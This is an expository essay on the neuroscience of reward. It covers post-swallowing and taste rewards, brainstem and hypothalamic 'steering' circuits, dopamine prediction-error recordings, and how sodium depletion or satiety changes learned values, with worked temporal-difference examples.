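Grove and colleagues treat tastes as cues and call internal nutrients and fluids "the final reinforcers of behaviour", although in ordinary speech the reward of a drink is its refreshing taste. In *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) make the general claim that the primary reward of food and drink is a signal that arises after swallowing, reflects resources such as energy and water, and depends on the animal's internal state and goals. In their account, earlier signals are secondary or proxy rewards, which help an animal learn and plan ahead but do not keep the behaviour going alone. They also describe the primary signals as subliminal. Whether an animal feels a reward is a separate matter from whether the reward trains it.

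The experiments with sweet-blind mice and stomach infusions support the claim that signals after swallowing can train preferences without a pleasant taste. There is also some evidence that taste depends on these signals. Grove, Hakimi and colleagues recorded from neurons in the front of the basolateral amygdala and found that responses to licking sucralose weakened within one session, while responses to sucrose held steady.

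The reactions of newborn babies make the strongest form of the claim harder to accept. In the 1970s the physiologist Jacob Steiner put drops of sweet and bitter liquid on the tongues of babies who had not yet been fed. The babies relaxed and sucked when they tasted the sweet liquid, but grimaced and pushed out the bitter liquid. They could not have learned that sweet things nourish or that bitter things may be poisonous. However, Steiner saw similar reactions in babies born without most of the forebrain, and Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found the same in rats whose brainstem they had disconnected from the rest of the brain. A brainstem reflex can produce these facial expressions without causing any learning.

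Saccharin gives more direct evidence that taste can train behaviour. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported in 1950 that hungry rats learned new responses to get saccharin solution, although it gave them no nourishment. However, the rats could have learned as pups that sweet milk fills the stomach, or been born with that expectation. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that mice remained attracted to sweetness after researchers silenced the gut pathway, and concludes that innate attraction and learned sugar preference use different circuits. This result does not rule out either explanation, because a stored value for sweetness would also survive the silencing, at least for a while.

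We can distinguish these possibilities by measuring how far a sweetener's value falls when calories never follow. Suppose a mouse expects any sweet drink to be worth 1. If sweetness itself brings a reward of 0.3 and sugar in the gut brings the other 0.7, then sucralose is worth only 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.5, its value falls from 1 to 0.65, then 0.475, and eventually settles at 0.3. If sweetness brings no reward itself and only leads the mouse to expect one, the value falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and eventually 0. Both versions explain why glucose overtakes a sweetener within 48 hours, but only the first explains why an animal with long experience of sweeteners would still choose one over water. The normal mice that drank more sucralose than water fit the first version, but they had only a few days to learn that sucralose brings no calories.

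The dispute is partly about the word "primary". Sweetness may well be a primary reward in the sense that it needs no earlier pairing, but Weber and colleagues are more concerned with what sustains the behaviour and serves the body. An innate taste could still be a proxy in their sense, because evolution, rather than the individual animal, linked it to nutrition. By that standard, the signal from SGLT1 also looks like a proxy, since it responds to MDG but not to fructose. Treating the gut signal rather than taste as the primary reward brings the reward closer to what the body needs, but the two still differ.

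Signals that arise after swallowing are also limited in what they can train. Grove, Hakimi and colleagues cite earlier work in which animals learned to lick a flavoured drink for an infusion of nutrients into the stomach, but did not learn to press a lever for one. Attempts to train such actions with infusions of water also failed. Delay cannot fully explain this, because the nutrients arrive just as late after a lick. The temporal-difference rule does not include this restriction, since its r changes the value of whatever came before, whether a flavour or a lever. The brain seems to have several innate training signals, each able to train a different range of things, and innate social drives may add others unrelated to food.

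### Electrical self-stimulation

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that a reward need not come through the senses. They implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and let them switch on a brief current by pressing a lever. Rats pressed hundreds of times an hour when the electrode was in certain places, especially the septal area near the front of the brain. They soon stopped when the experimenters turned the current off. At other sites the current had little effect, or the rats avoided it.

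The current gave the rats no food, water or other benefit, and they had never experienced it together with one, so it was a primary reward by the definition used for pellets. The experiment shows that the right brain activity is enough to train an action, even when it corresponds to nothing good for the body. The stimulated site may not be where the brain normally generates reward, because an electrode activates many kinds of cell, as well as fibres passing through.

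The rat's pressing also does not show which term of the temporal-difference rule the current affects. If the current acts as a reward of 1, the value of pressing levels off at 1, as the value of the sound did with the pellet. If the current instead forces the error signal to 1 regardless of what the rat expects, the value rises without limit, to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on with a learning rate of 0.5. A rat would keep pressing in either case. Persistent pressing is, however, evidence against the possibility that the current only raises the rat's estimate of value, because that effect would fade with learning, as in the maze.

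Self-stimulation tests can also miss an innate training signal. Grove, Hakimi and colleagues let mice stimulate their own dopamine fibres in the front of the basolateral amygdala, the same fibres through which they had learned to prefer a flavour. The mice did not work for the stimulation when no flavour was paired with it.

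## Is there a separate part of the brain that specifies reward?

Many of the innate signals that train an animal reach the rest of the brain through the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, or through the hypothalamus just above it. For example, signals from sugar in the gut pass through the brainstem, and signals from water in the blood pass through the hypothalamus. Some researchers therefore place the whole reward function in these regions and treat most of the remaining brain as a system that learns from it. This is a claim about anatomy as well as function. A brain could compute reward separately from learned value even if the neurons responsible for each sat side by side.

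### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised in 2026), divides the brain by whether each region learns from scratch, meaning that its early outputs are useless to the animal and become useful only through experience. He assigns the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum to a Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. On his account, the Learning Subsystem has innate features, including its learning rules and overall wiring plan, but lacks content at birth.

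Some Steering circuits produce behavior on their own. A dark shape expanding overhead is often a bird, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and connects directly to one that makes them run. A mouse that had to learn this reaction might be killed before it did. Other Steering circuits send training signals, including reward, to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes uses this to explain why animals with similar learning machinery behave so differently. In his deliberately simple example, a squirrel's brainstem might send a reward for burying nuts, and a human's for gaining status.

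His main argument for the division is that a genome can connect a detector to a reaction only if the detector develops in a predictable place. The visual cortex learns its categories from experience, so the neurons that come to respond to expanding dark shapes may differ from one mouse to the next, and some mice may have none. The innate reaction therefore needs its own detector, which Byrnes locates in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain. He sees the same duplication in fruit flies, where smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn.

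The argument depends on how blank the cortex is at birth. If a certain patch of cortex reliably developed an innate response to faces, the genome could connect that patch to a reward circuit. So the argument shows that innate rewards need detectors in predictable places, but we would need more evidence to conclude that all of those places are in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

### How could an innate circuit reward a social event?

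By the same argument, social rewards are hard to explain. The gut has a sensor for glucose, but the body has no sensor for insults or admiration. People recognise these through learned concepts, which an innate circuit cannot access directly. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) treats this as a symbol grounding problem, the problem of how an internal pattern becomes connected to what it stands for. His proposed solution combines crude visual detectors in the superior colliculus, supervised learning in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that redirect attention and change the rate of learning.

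A simplified example shows how these parts could work together. Suppose a brainstem circuit responds to faces and voices. Byrnes cites evidence that such circuits draw a newborn's attention to both. When the detector fires, the baby attends to the person, so the cortex is representing that person at the same moment. The amygdala receives this cortical activity and learns to predict the detector's output:

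P becomes P + α(D − P)

Here P is the prediction, α is the learning rate, and D is 1 when the detector fires and 0 otherwise. After enough meetings with a person, the cortical pattern for that person produces a high P even when the brain is only remembering them. An innate circuit that receives P can then react to the thought of that person without access to the rest of the thought.

With a constant learning rate, however, this would not last. Each time someone remembers an absent friend, D = 0, so if α is 0.5, P would fall from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The brainstem could prevent this by keeping α near 0 except when the detector fires. But mistaken associations would then also fade slowly, because the brain would learn little from the moments that could correct them.

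P is a learned signal that the amygdala adjusts to match a detector, whereas value, V, estimates future reward. The rule that turns P into reward could therefore be fixed at birth, even though experience determines which events raise P. This makes innate social drives compatible with the two-subsystem picture, but it does not show that the brain works this way. A drive to be liked would require both recognising a person and a further innate rule that distinguishes friendly from hostile attention.

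### What the cell atlases counted

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) argue that the division is visible in the brain's cells. They draw on several atlases of the mouse brain from 2023. To make such an atlas, researchers measure which genes are active in each of a very large number of cells, then use a computer to group cells with similar patterns. Each group counts as a cell type, and the atlases contain thousands of them.

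The atlases show the most cell types in the brainstem, the hypothalamus, the thalamus and the pallidum, a group of structures beneath the cortex. Many neuroscientists had expected the greatest variety in the cortex, and one estimate put the number of cortical types as high as 1,000. Areas of the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations. But most of the small clusters of neurons that make up the hypothalamus and brainstem consist of distinctive, specialised types.

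Chen and Macosko compared the number of types in each region with the number of neurons there, and describe the relation as a power law:

number of types = c × (number of neurons)^k

For the learning regions k is below 1, so types increase more slowly than neurons. They describe k as above 1 for the steering regions. With invented values of 0.25 for learning regions and 1.25 for steering regions, a region with 16 times as many neurons as another of the same kind would have twice as many types if it were a learning region and 32 times as many if it were a steering region. The larger steering region would have half as many neurons per type on average, so the pattern could not continue indefinitely.

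Chen and Macosko explain the contrast by what each kind of region has to do. A general-purpose learning circuit can gain capacity by adding copies of itself, and its content comes from experience. But copying a circuit for itch does not produce a circuit for thirst, which needs different inputs, outputs and timing. Each one has to evolve separately, and they infer that this requires new cell types. They conclude that the steering regions are the animal's reward function, and compare them to the rule in a chess program that assigns +1 to a win and −1 to a loss, from which all of the program's strategy follows.

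The atlases are better evidence for innate circuitry than for reward. If a region has many specialised cell types, its genes probably specify much of its circuitry, but that circuitry need not produce reward. Chen and Macosko's main example is swallowing, in which a circuit in the lower brainstem coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing. This takes intricate innate wiring, but swallowing is a reflex and the circuit does not have to train anything. They also describe the retina, where neuroscientists found dozens of cell types with specific roles in processing light, but nobody infers from this that the retina is a reward function.

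A reward function also doesn't need many cell types. The chess rule fits in a line of code, and a brain could in principle use one kind of neuron to carry signals from many sensors. The number of types depends partly on how finely the researchers divide the groups. Comparing regions of one mouse's brain does not show how those regions changed over evolution, although Chen and Macosko use the comparison to help explain the rapid growth of the human cortex.

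The atlas argument also didn't arrive at Byrnes's two subsystems independently, since Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the concept and helping them write the paper. But they draw the boundary differently. They place the pallidum among the steering regions, whereas Byrnes assigns most of the basal ganglia, which include the striatum and pallidum, to the Learning Subsystem.

Experiments that activate particular cells provide more direct evidence about reward. Chen and Macosko cite rodent studies in which stimulating specific groups of steering neurons produced thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea and a state resembling social isolation. They also cite patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity during stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. The rodent results suggest that at least some drives have dedicated cells. The human cases are harder to interpret because one reported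 effect was déjà vu, which depends on memory and is not obviously a reward or a punishment. If stimulating these regions can activate memories, the patients' shame may also have depended on what they had learned.

Chen and Macosko add the example of wild caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants grow earlier, but the caribou still migrate by day length. This is good evidence for an innate rule that experience does not correct. However, the rule might control the migration directly, as with the mouse's flight from a bird, without rewarding anything. To support a separate reward function, researchers need to trace an innate signal into the circuits that learn.

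### A model with two pathways

In 2007 Randall O'Reilly and colleagues proposed a model of those circuits called PVLV, for "primary value" and "learned value". The primary value system handles the moment when a reward arrives. Part of it excites dopamine neurons in response to the reward, and O'Reilly and colleagues suggested the lateral hypothalamus as a source of this signal. Another part, in the nucleus accumbens, learns to expect the reward and cancels the excitation. The learned value system, in the central nucleus of the amygdala, learns which cues come before reward and excites dopamine neurons when one of them appears. Despite its name, the primary value system contains both the reward r and a learned prediction of it.

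When a sound is followed by a pellet, PVLV can predict the same dopamine responses as the temporal-difference rule, so recordings from this task alone cannot distinguish the two theories. With a learning rate of 0.5, after the first pellet the accumbens predicts a reward of 0.5 and the amygdala responds to the sound with 0.5. On the second trial, the dopamine neurons therefore produce a burst of 0.5 at the sound and another of 0.5 at the pellet.

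The temporal-difference rule and PVLV make different predictions when there is a longer gap between cue and reward. In the temporal-difference rule, value passes back one step at a time, so the burst should move gradually from the reward to the cue. In PVLV, the burst at the reward shrinks while the burst at the cue grows, and no burst appears in between. *Glutamate inputs send prediction error of reward but not negative value* (Amo, Uchida and Watabe-Uchida, 2023) cites an earlier experiment that found the gradual shift. That result counts against PVLV, at least for the neurons in that experiment.

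PVLV predicts that without the accumbens, a fully expected pellet should again trigger a full burst, while the response to the sound survives. Without the central amygdala, the response to the sound should disappear, but the accumbens should still cancel the response to the expected pellet. In second-order conditioning, a familiar cue takes the place of the reward. The temporal-difference rule uses the same mechanism for this as for ordinary conditioning, but PVLV needs another route because its learned value system learns only when a primary reward is present or expected. Damage could therefore abolish one kind of learning and spare the other, and O'Reilly and colleagues pointed to lesion studies with this pattern.

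### Recording the inputs to dopamine neurons

If signals for reward and prediction reached the midbrain through separate pathways, recordings should show a different kind of signal in each. In many models, excitatory glutamate neurons carried the reward signal, inhibitory GABA neurons carried the prediction, and dopamine neurons subtracted the prediction from the reward.

Researchers first had to find which neurons send input directly to dopamine neurons. Watabe-Uchida, Zhu and colleagues (2012) traced these inputs with a modified rabies virus in *Whole-brain mapping of direct inputs to midbrain dopamine neurons*. The virus starts in dopamine neurons and spreads backwards across a single connection, so it marks only the neurons that contact them directly. The inputs came from a wider range of areas than neuroscientists had thought, including areas involved in movement, touch and the control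 of internal organs.

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed and mixed information in monosynaptic inputs to dopamine neurons*, recorded from the input neurons on this map while awake mice performed conditioning tasks in which cues predicted outcomes. To find these neurons, they combined the virus with optogenetics. They placed electrodes in an input area, shone light on it and identified the neurons that fired in response as direct inputs.

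Tian and colleagues found signals of actual and predicted reward in several brain areas, and many single neurons carried a combination of the two. The areas included the striatum, which Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem, and the lateral hypothalamus and parts of the brainstem, which he assigns to the Steering Subsystem. The signals in many inputs to the dopamine neurons already resembled a partial prediction error, but the dopamine neurons carried a more complete and consistent one. *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning*, a study of domestic chicks, found a similar variety of responses in the striatum and in the tegmentum, a part of the brainstem. In the chicks' tegmentum, the sum of two types of response matched the temporal-difference error well, but one of those types came from a single neuron.

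These results rule out the idea that one area sends reward and another sends prediction. Amo and colleagues tested whether different transmitters carry the two signals instead. They gave mouse dopamine neurons a protein that glows when glutamate reaches them, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. When the mouse received a drop of water, the glow was smaller if water had been more likely, which should not happen if glutamate carries only reward. The glow also rose at odours that predicted water and fell below its resting level when expected water did not arrive.

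In a second task, an early odour predicted a later one, which predicted water. The glutamate response to the later odour was largest when nothing had predicted it and smallest when the early odour always predicted it. In simpler tasks, a mouse often licks in anticipation of water, so a neuron involved in licking can appear to signal a prediction. This is less of a problem in the second task because the odours come well before the water.

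Amo and colleagues also found that unpleasant events increased glutamate input to the dopamine neurons but inhibited the neurons themselves, so other inputs, probably ones that release GABA, must outweigh the excitation. Opioid drugs made the dopamine response to these events more positive without changing the glutamate response.

The fibre measures the combined release from many neurons, so it can't show whether each of them carries a mixture. When a fully expected pellet arrives, one group of glutamate neurons might increase its activity by 1 in response, while another decreases its activity by 1 because the prediction has ended. The total change would be 0, matching the prediction error, even though no single neuron computed an error. Tian and colleagues' single-cell recordings are stronger evidence for mixing because they show it within individual neurons.

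### Does mixed wiring rule out separate functions?

A downstream circuit could recover the reward exactly from neurons that mix it with other signals. If one neuron carries r + V and another carries r − V, adding them gives 2r. At a fully expected pellet, with r and V both 1, the neurons carry 2 and 0, which add up to 2. At the sound, with r = 0 and V = 1, they carry 1 and −1, which add up to 0. An experimenter recording from these neurons would find none that signaled reward alone. This arithmetic is not evidence that any circuit in the brain performs the addition.

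A more serious limit of these recordings is that they show where a signal appears, which may be far from where it originates. Dopamine neurons are in the midbrain, part of the brainstem, so on Byrnes's map a learned prediction has to enter the Steering Subsystem before anything there can compute an error. A hypothalamic neuron that responds to a cue may have changed through learning, or it may just be receiving a prediction from the striatum or amygdala. If silencing those areas removed the neuron's response to the cue but not its response to water, the learning probably happened elsewhere. But if learned signals can appear anywhere in the Steering Subsystem, only evidence about where learning changes connections could refute the theory.

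What these experiments call "reward" may also be partly learned. Tian et al. and Amo et al. timed the reward from the delivery of water to the mouth. If the taste of water is partly a learned cue for hydration, even an input that seems to carry pure reward could be carrying learned value.

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) gave mice a particular odour and then, in place of a natural reward, stimulated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. Over training, accumbens neurons with the D1 type of dopamine receptor responded increasingly to the odour but not to the dopamine itself, so their activity resembled V. Dopamine neurons also began to respond to the odour, and their activity dipped when the stimulation was omitted, but these responses were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water.

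They then activated the D1 neurons directly in mice without this training. Dopamine release rose briefly when the activation began and fell when it stopped. During steady activation, release was slightly reduced, as the temporal-difference rule predicts when γ is below 1. The circuit therefore seems to turn V into γV(next) − V(now) without having to learn how. This fits Byrnes's view that the Learning Subsystem has innate learning rules, and it shows that a circuit can be innate without specifying any reward. However, the mice were awake, so other brain regions could still have contributed, according to Kauê Costa, a psychologist who was not involved in the study (Mesa, 2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*).

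The most useful experiment for testing whether a separate part of the brain specifies reward gave real water to thirsty mice. The mice learned that an odour predicted water on 90 per cent of trials, and sometimes received water without any odour. Campbell and colleagues then silenced part of the accumbens with muscimol, a drug that mimics GABA, and recorded from the dopamine neurons. The table compares the result with the predictions for a cue and a reward worth 1, with γ = 1.

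| Condition | Response to the cue | Response to predicted reward | Response to unpredicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained animal, nothing silenced | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Temporal-difference rule, value silenced | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PVLV, accumbens silenced | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PVLV, central amygdala silenced | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mice with the accumbens silenced | Reduced | Much larger than usual | No increase |

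The smaller response to the cue fits the temporal-difference rule better than PVLV, which attributes that response to the amygdala. But the response only shrank, so the drug may have missed some of the value neurons, or the amygdala may supply the rest. Under either theory, the last column is the most relevant to separation, because silencing the accumbens interfered with the prediction without increasing the response to unexpected water. The reward signal therefore does not seem to come from the neurons that stored this prediction. The dopamine system can thus receive reward and prediction from different sources, even though many of the neurons in between carry both.

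The experiment does not identify the source of the reward signal. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton who was not involved, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain sets the value of a reward. For water, one candidate is a group of GABA neurons in the lateral hypothalamus. When Grove and colleagues silenced them, the late dopamine response to hydration disappeared. Together the two experiments come close to a double dissociation, in which one intervention removes the prediction and leaves the reward while another does the reverse. But they concern different dopamine signals, one a burst within seconds of water reaching the mouth and the other a slow rise that lasts for many minutes. A stricter test would be to silence the hypothalamic neurons in mice that already prefer a flavour paired with water, and check whether the preference fades gradually.

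## How does the body's need change what is rewarding?

Silencing neurons can stop something from being rewarding to an animal whose needs have not changed. An experimenter can also change the need while keeping the cue, the reward and everything the animal has learned the same. The best test uses a need the animal has never felt, such as a need for sodium. Laboratory food contains so much salt that a rat can grow up without ever running short of it.

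### A lever that predicts disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested 12 rats, each with a tube in its mouth that delivered solutions whether or not the rat wanted to drink. During training, a metal lever came out of the wall together with a sound, and then a salt solution three times as strong as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth. Another lever, on the opposite wall and with its own sound, came before a sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect.

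After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that put the body in a state of sodium shortage overnight. The next day they presented the levers without any solution, so the rats could not find out that the salt would now taste good.

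The first time the salt lever appeared during the shortage, the rats went straight to it and were sniffing and nibbling it within a few seconds. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever had come out. The rats approached the sugar lever no more than before and still ignored the third lever, so the shortage had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. Robinson and Berridge concede that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to treat a lever as something to approach.

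Later that day, the solution followed the lever again. The rats now mostly responded to the salt by sticking out their tongues, as they do for pleasant tastes, and their disgust reactions fell to less than half the earlier level. But tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive. Several days later, when the rats' sodium had returned to normal, the lever had lost most of its attraction, although their last taste of the strong solution had been pleasant.

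### Why a stored value cannot explain the approach

Suppose the salt solution brings a reward of −1 normally and 1 during a shortage. After training, the temporal-difference rule gives the lever a value of about −1. This value changes only when the rat experiences a prediction error, and the drugs alone do not produce one, so on test day the lever should still be worth about −1 and the rat should still avoid it.

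If salt had followed the lever, the error would have been 1 − (−1) = 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the lever's value would have risen from −1 to 0 after one taste and to 0.5 after another. No salt came in the test, so the first error would have been 0 − (−1) = 1, and the value would have risen to −0.5, then −0.25, and so on towards 0. Seeing the lever repeatedly without salt could have made the rats less wary of it, but not eager. The rule also fails to explain what the rats did after they recovered. By then the lever had come before pleasant salt, so the rule predicts that its value would have stayed positive until the rats tasted the salt again and found it disgusting.

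Including the rat's sodium level in the situation would let the lever have one value in a normal rat and another in a depleted one, but these rats had never been depleted, so they could not have learned the second value. That value might start at 0, or it might be based on the rat's nearest experience, which was of disgusting salt, and in either case the lever would not attract the rat.

A value of −1 does not record what was unpleasant. A lever that predicted a mild shock could have the same value, and a sodium shortage should not make that lever attractive. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered the salty taste and that their brains recalculated its value.

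### Recordings during a first shortage

To find the brain areas involved, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity, in another 21 rats. In rats that encountered the salt lever while short of sodium, Fos in the front part of the nucleus accumbens shell was 1,700 per cent above its level in normal rats. It also rose in the VTA. A sodium shortage without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer areas. Because Fos builds up slowly, it cannot show whether the activity came before the rats' approach to the lever or resulted from it.

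In an earlier experiment, described in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), researchers recorded single neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the accumbens. Rats learned that one tone predicted intense salt and another predicted sugar. During training, only the sugar tone triggered strong firing. In the rats' first sodium shortage, before they had tasted salt again, the salt tone triggered at least as much firing as the sugar tone. A tone that predicted nothing still had little effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that because neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, the recordings could show a value rising from zero rather than changing from negative to positive.

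Dopamine neurons also respond differently to the taste of salt during a shortage. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded from the VTA of six rats. A tone came before sugar on three quarters of trials and before salt on the rest. In normal rats, dopamine activity rose when the rats drank sugar and fell below its resting level when salt arrived. In salt-depleted rats, it rose for both, and more for salt. The rats could not tell from the tone which solution was coming, so the reversed response to salt must reflect its taste. The response to sugar became smaller, as expected if the tone now predicted something good on every trial, making the sugar less of a surprise.

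These recordings do not show that dopamine causes the change. When Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the accumbens, salt-depleted rats drank as much salt solution as before. Temporarily shutting down the whole accumbens reduced drinking, but rats still drank more when they were short of salt. The researchers infer that the switch from disgust to appetite happens elsewhere and that dopamine neurons only receive the result.

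### Adjusting a remembered reward

Zhang and colleagues keep the stored value but adjust it whenever the animal meets the cue. Their need factor, κ, is 1 when the animal's condition is the same as during training. It is greater than 1 when the need has grown, and between 0 and 1 when the need has shrunk. They propose two ways of using it:

adjusted value = κ × r + γV(next)

adjusted value = r + log κ + γV(next)

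Here r is the reward that the animal associates with the cue. If nothing else follows the salt, V(next) is 0. If r is −1 and κ rises to 7.4, which has a natural logarithm of about 2, the first formula gives 7.4 × −1 = −7.4, so a sodium shortage would make the lever even more repulsive. The second gives −1 + 2 = 1. Multiplying by a positive number works for hunger and satiety, where food only becomes more or less rewarding, but only the additive formula can make a negative value positive.

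Multiplying by a negative number would also turn a negative value positive, but Zhang and colleagues reject this because it would reverse the ranking of similar things. If a mild, a medium and a strong salt solution were worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting one the best. Adding 4 to each gives 3, 2 and 1, so the mildest remains the best.

The need factor must also be specific to salt. If the brain added 2 to the value of every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would have become attractive too. So this fix works only if the rat remembers which lever predicted salt. It also doesn't predict the reversal, because Zhang and colleagues choose between the formulas based on whether the value changes sign.

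### A separate value for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, build the memory of what a cue predicts into the stored values. Their model learns one value for salt, another for sugar and so on, each from its own prediction error. When the animal has to choose, it multiplies each value by its current need for that reward and adds the results:

V(total) = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

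Each m is a weight for one kind of reward. The stored salt value is now close to a prediction of how much salt is coming, and the weight determines whether that is good or bad. If the weight for salt is −1 in a normal rat and +1 in a salt-depleted one, a stored salt value of 1 is worth −1 before depletion and +1 after it, without any learning. The weight for sugar stays at 1 in the table.

| Lever | Stored salt value | Stored sugar value | Total in a normal rat | Total in a depleted rat |
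|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This matches what the rats did with all three levers. As long as needs stay constant, the total equals the value from the ordinary temporal-difference rule, so experiments on animals that are always equally thirsty cannot distinguish the two.

Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, use the same change of weight as an example, but their model feeds the needs into a single neural network. They tested it with a simulated agent that moved between four rooms, each of which met a different need. Networks that received the needs as input learned to tour all the rooms when that was the best strategy. Of 41 networks without this input, only one learned the tour, although their rewards depended on the needs in exactly the same way. A learner whose rewards depend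 on its needs therefore does much better if it receives those needs as input. But a single network has to generalise from the needs it met in training, whereas separate values for each need give the right total for a new combination immediately.

If the brain kept separate values, different dopamine neurons might signal prediction errors for different rewards. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. In 7 of the neurons, the response depended on the type of reward as well as on how much the monkey liked it. Some fired less for a large piece of banana, although it was one of the monkey's two favourite rewards. Most of the neurons mixed the two types in different proportions. The sample is very small, and the result differs from the earlier finding by Schultz and colleagues that dopamine neurons respond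 alike to juice and apple. However, Grove and colleagues also found that partly different dopamine neurons respond to water and food.

The basic model learns about every reward equally well, whether or not the animal needs it. Millidge and colleagues cite contrary evidence that when animals learned a task while sated, their dopamine neurons later responded as if the animals had learned nothing. They therefore propose a version in which need also scales the error that drives learning. This version has difficulty explaining how the rats learned about salt when they had no use for it. A weight of 0 would have prevented the learning, and a weight of −1 would have pushed the stored value in the wrong direction, so for salt the speed of learning would have to depend on the size of the weight and not on its sign.

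### Rats that kept pressing for food

In 1992 the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then tested them when they were no longer hungry, with the lever delivering nothing. He reported that they kept pressing, and that only rats that had previously eaten the food while sated pressed less. This contradicts both repairs, which predict that a rat should lose interest in working for food as soon as it is full. With a stored food value of 1 and a weight that falls from 1 to 0.1, the value of pressing the lever would immediately fall to 0.1.

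*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes a replication with food pellets, in which reduced hunger alone had no detectable effect on pressing. The rats lacked what psychologists call *incentive learning*, which means learning what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state. The effect of this experience depended on how long the rats had trained. In other experiments, rats with very long training kept pressing even after experiencing directly that the outcome was no longer worth having, as if pressing had become a habit.

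Incentive learning also applies when the need changes from hunger to thirst. Steven Byrnes, who proposed the Learning and Steering Subsystems, discusses such an experiment in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay updated in 2026. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Later, when they were thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. But rats that had drunk the sugar water while thirsty, before ever seeing the lever, pressed it much more.

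An ordinary stored value for pressing the lever cannot explain this, because the rats had the helpful experience before they had ever pressed it. They seem to have combined two facts they had to learn, that the lever brings sugar water and that sugar water is good when they are thirsty. In the salt experiment, the rats behaved as if they already knew that salt is good when the body lacks it.

### Why did salt and food give different results?

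Robinson and Berridge explain the difference by the kind of learning. In their experiment, the lever was a Pavlovian cue, which predicted an outcome that came whatever the rat did. Balleine's rats were choosing an action, and Robinson and Berridge argue that such choices rely on memories of how good the outcome was in the past. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011), in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, provide some support for separate mechanisms. They found that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped a cue from increasing either rats' approach to food or their lever pressing, and they conclude that incentive learning depends on dopamine in a different way.

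However, Balleine's own rats did not follow this division. To eat, they had to press the lever and then push open a flap in front of the food. Both are actions, but only pressing required incentive learning. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing when they were sated but did not open the flap. Rats trained while sated pressed slowly when they became hungry but opened the flap often. In another experiment, rats trained while thirsty later became hungry, and they immediately favoured the action that had brought sugar over the one that had brought salt water.

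In Byrnes's account, the brain learns a general value, which can spread back through many steps from a reward to the actions that lead to it. It also learns specific predictions, such as that salt is about to reach the tongue, which are strong only when the event is close. An innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem combines the specific prediction with the body's sodium level and produces a reward. He proposes a similar arrangement for social rewards, in which the amygdala's learned prediction triggers an innate reaction.

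In the salt experiment, the lever came immediately before the salt, so P was high. When the rats became salt-depleted, the innate circuit responded differently to the same prediction. In Balleine's experiment, a rat at the lever still had to walk to the food and open the flap, so P might be close to 0 there. That leaves the circuit nothing to respond to, and the rat keeps pressing because of the general value it learned when it was hungrier. At the flap, P is high, so the rat's full stomach can change the circuit's response.

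Byrnes illustrates this with the experience of Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist who worked with Balleine. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon and was sick in the evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning he set off to buy more watermelon, felt queasy only when he came near the stalls, and gagged when he tasted it. In his update, Byrnes adds that after such an experience, people can feel sick just thinking about the food, so in humans the specific predictions can apply more widely than he first suggested.

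Delay cannot be the whole explanation. By Byrnes's own description, the salt lever stayed out for eight seconds before the salt arrived, yet the rats approached it almost immediately. Eight seconds is probably as long as a rat needs to get from a lever to a food tray. It may matter more that the salt lever remained in view until the salt came, with nothing else happening in between. An experiment could test this by leaving several seconds between withdrawing the lever and delivering the salt. If Byrnes is right, depleted rats should then be much less attracted to the lever, although it would still be a Pavlovian cue.

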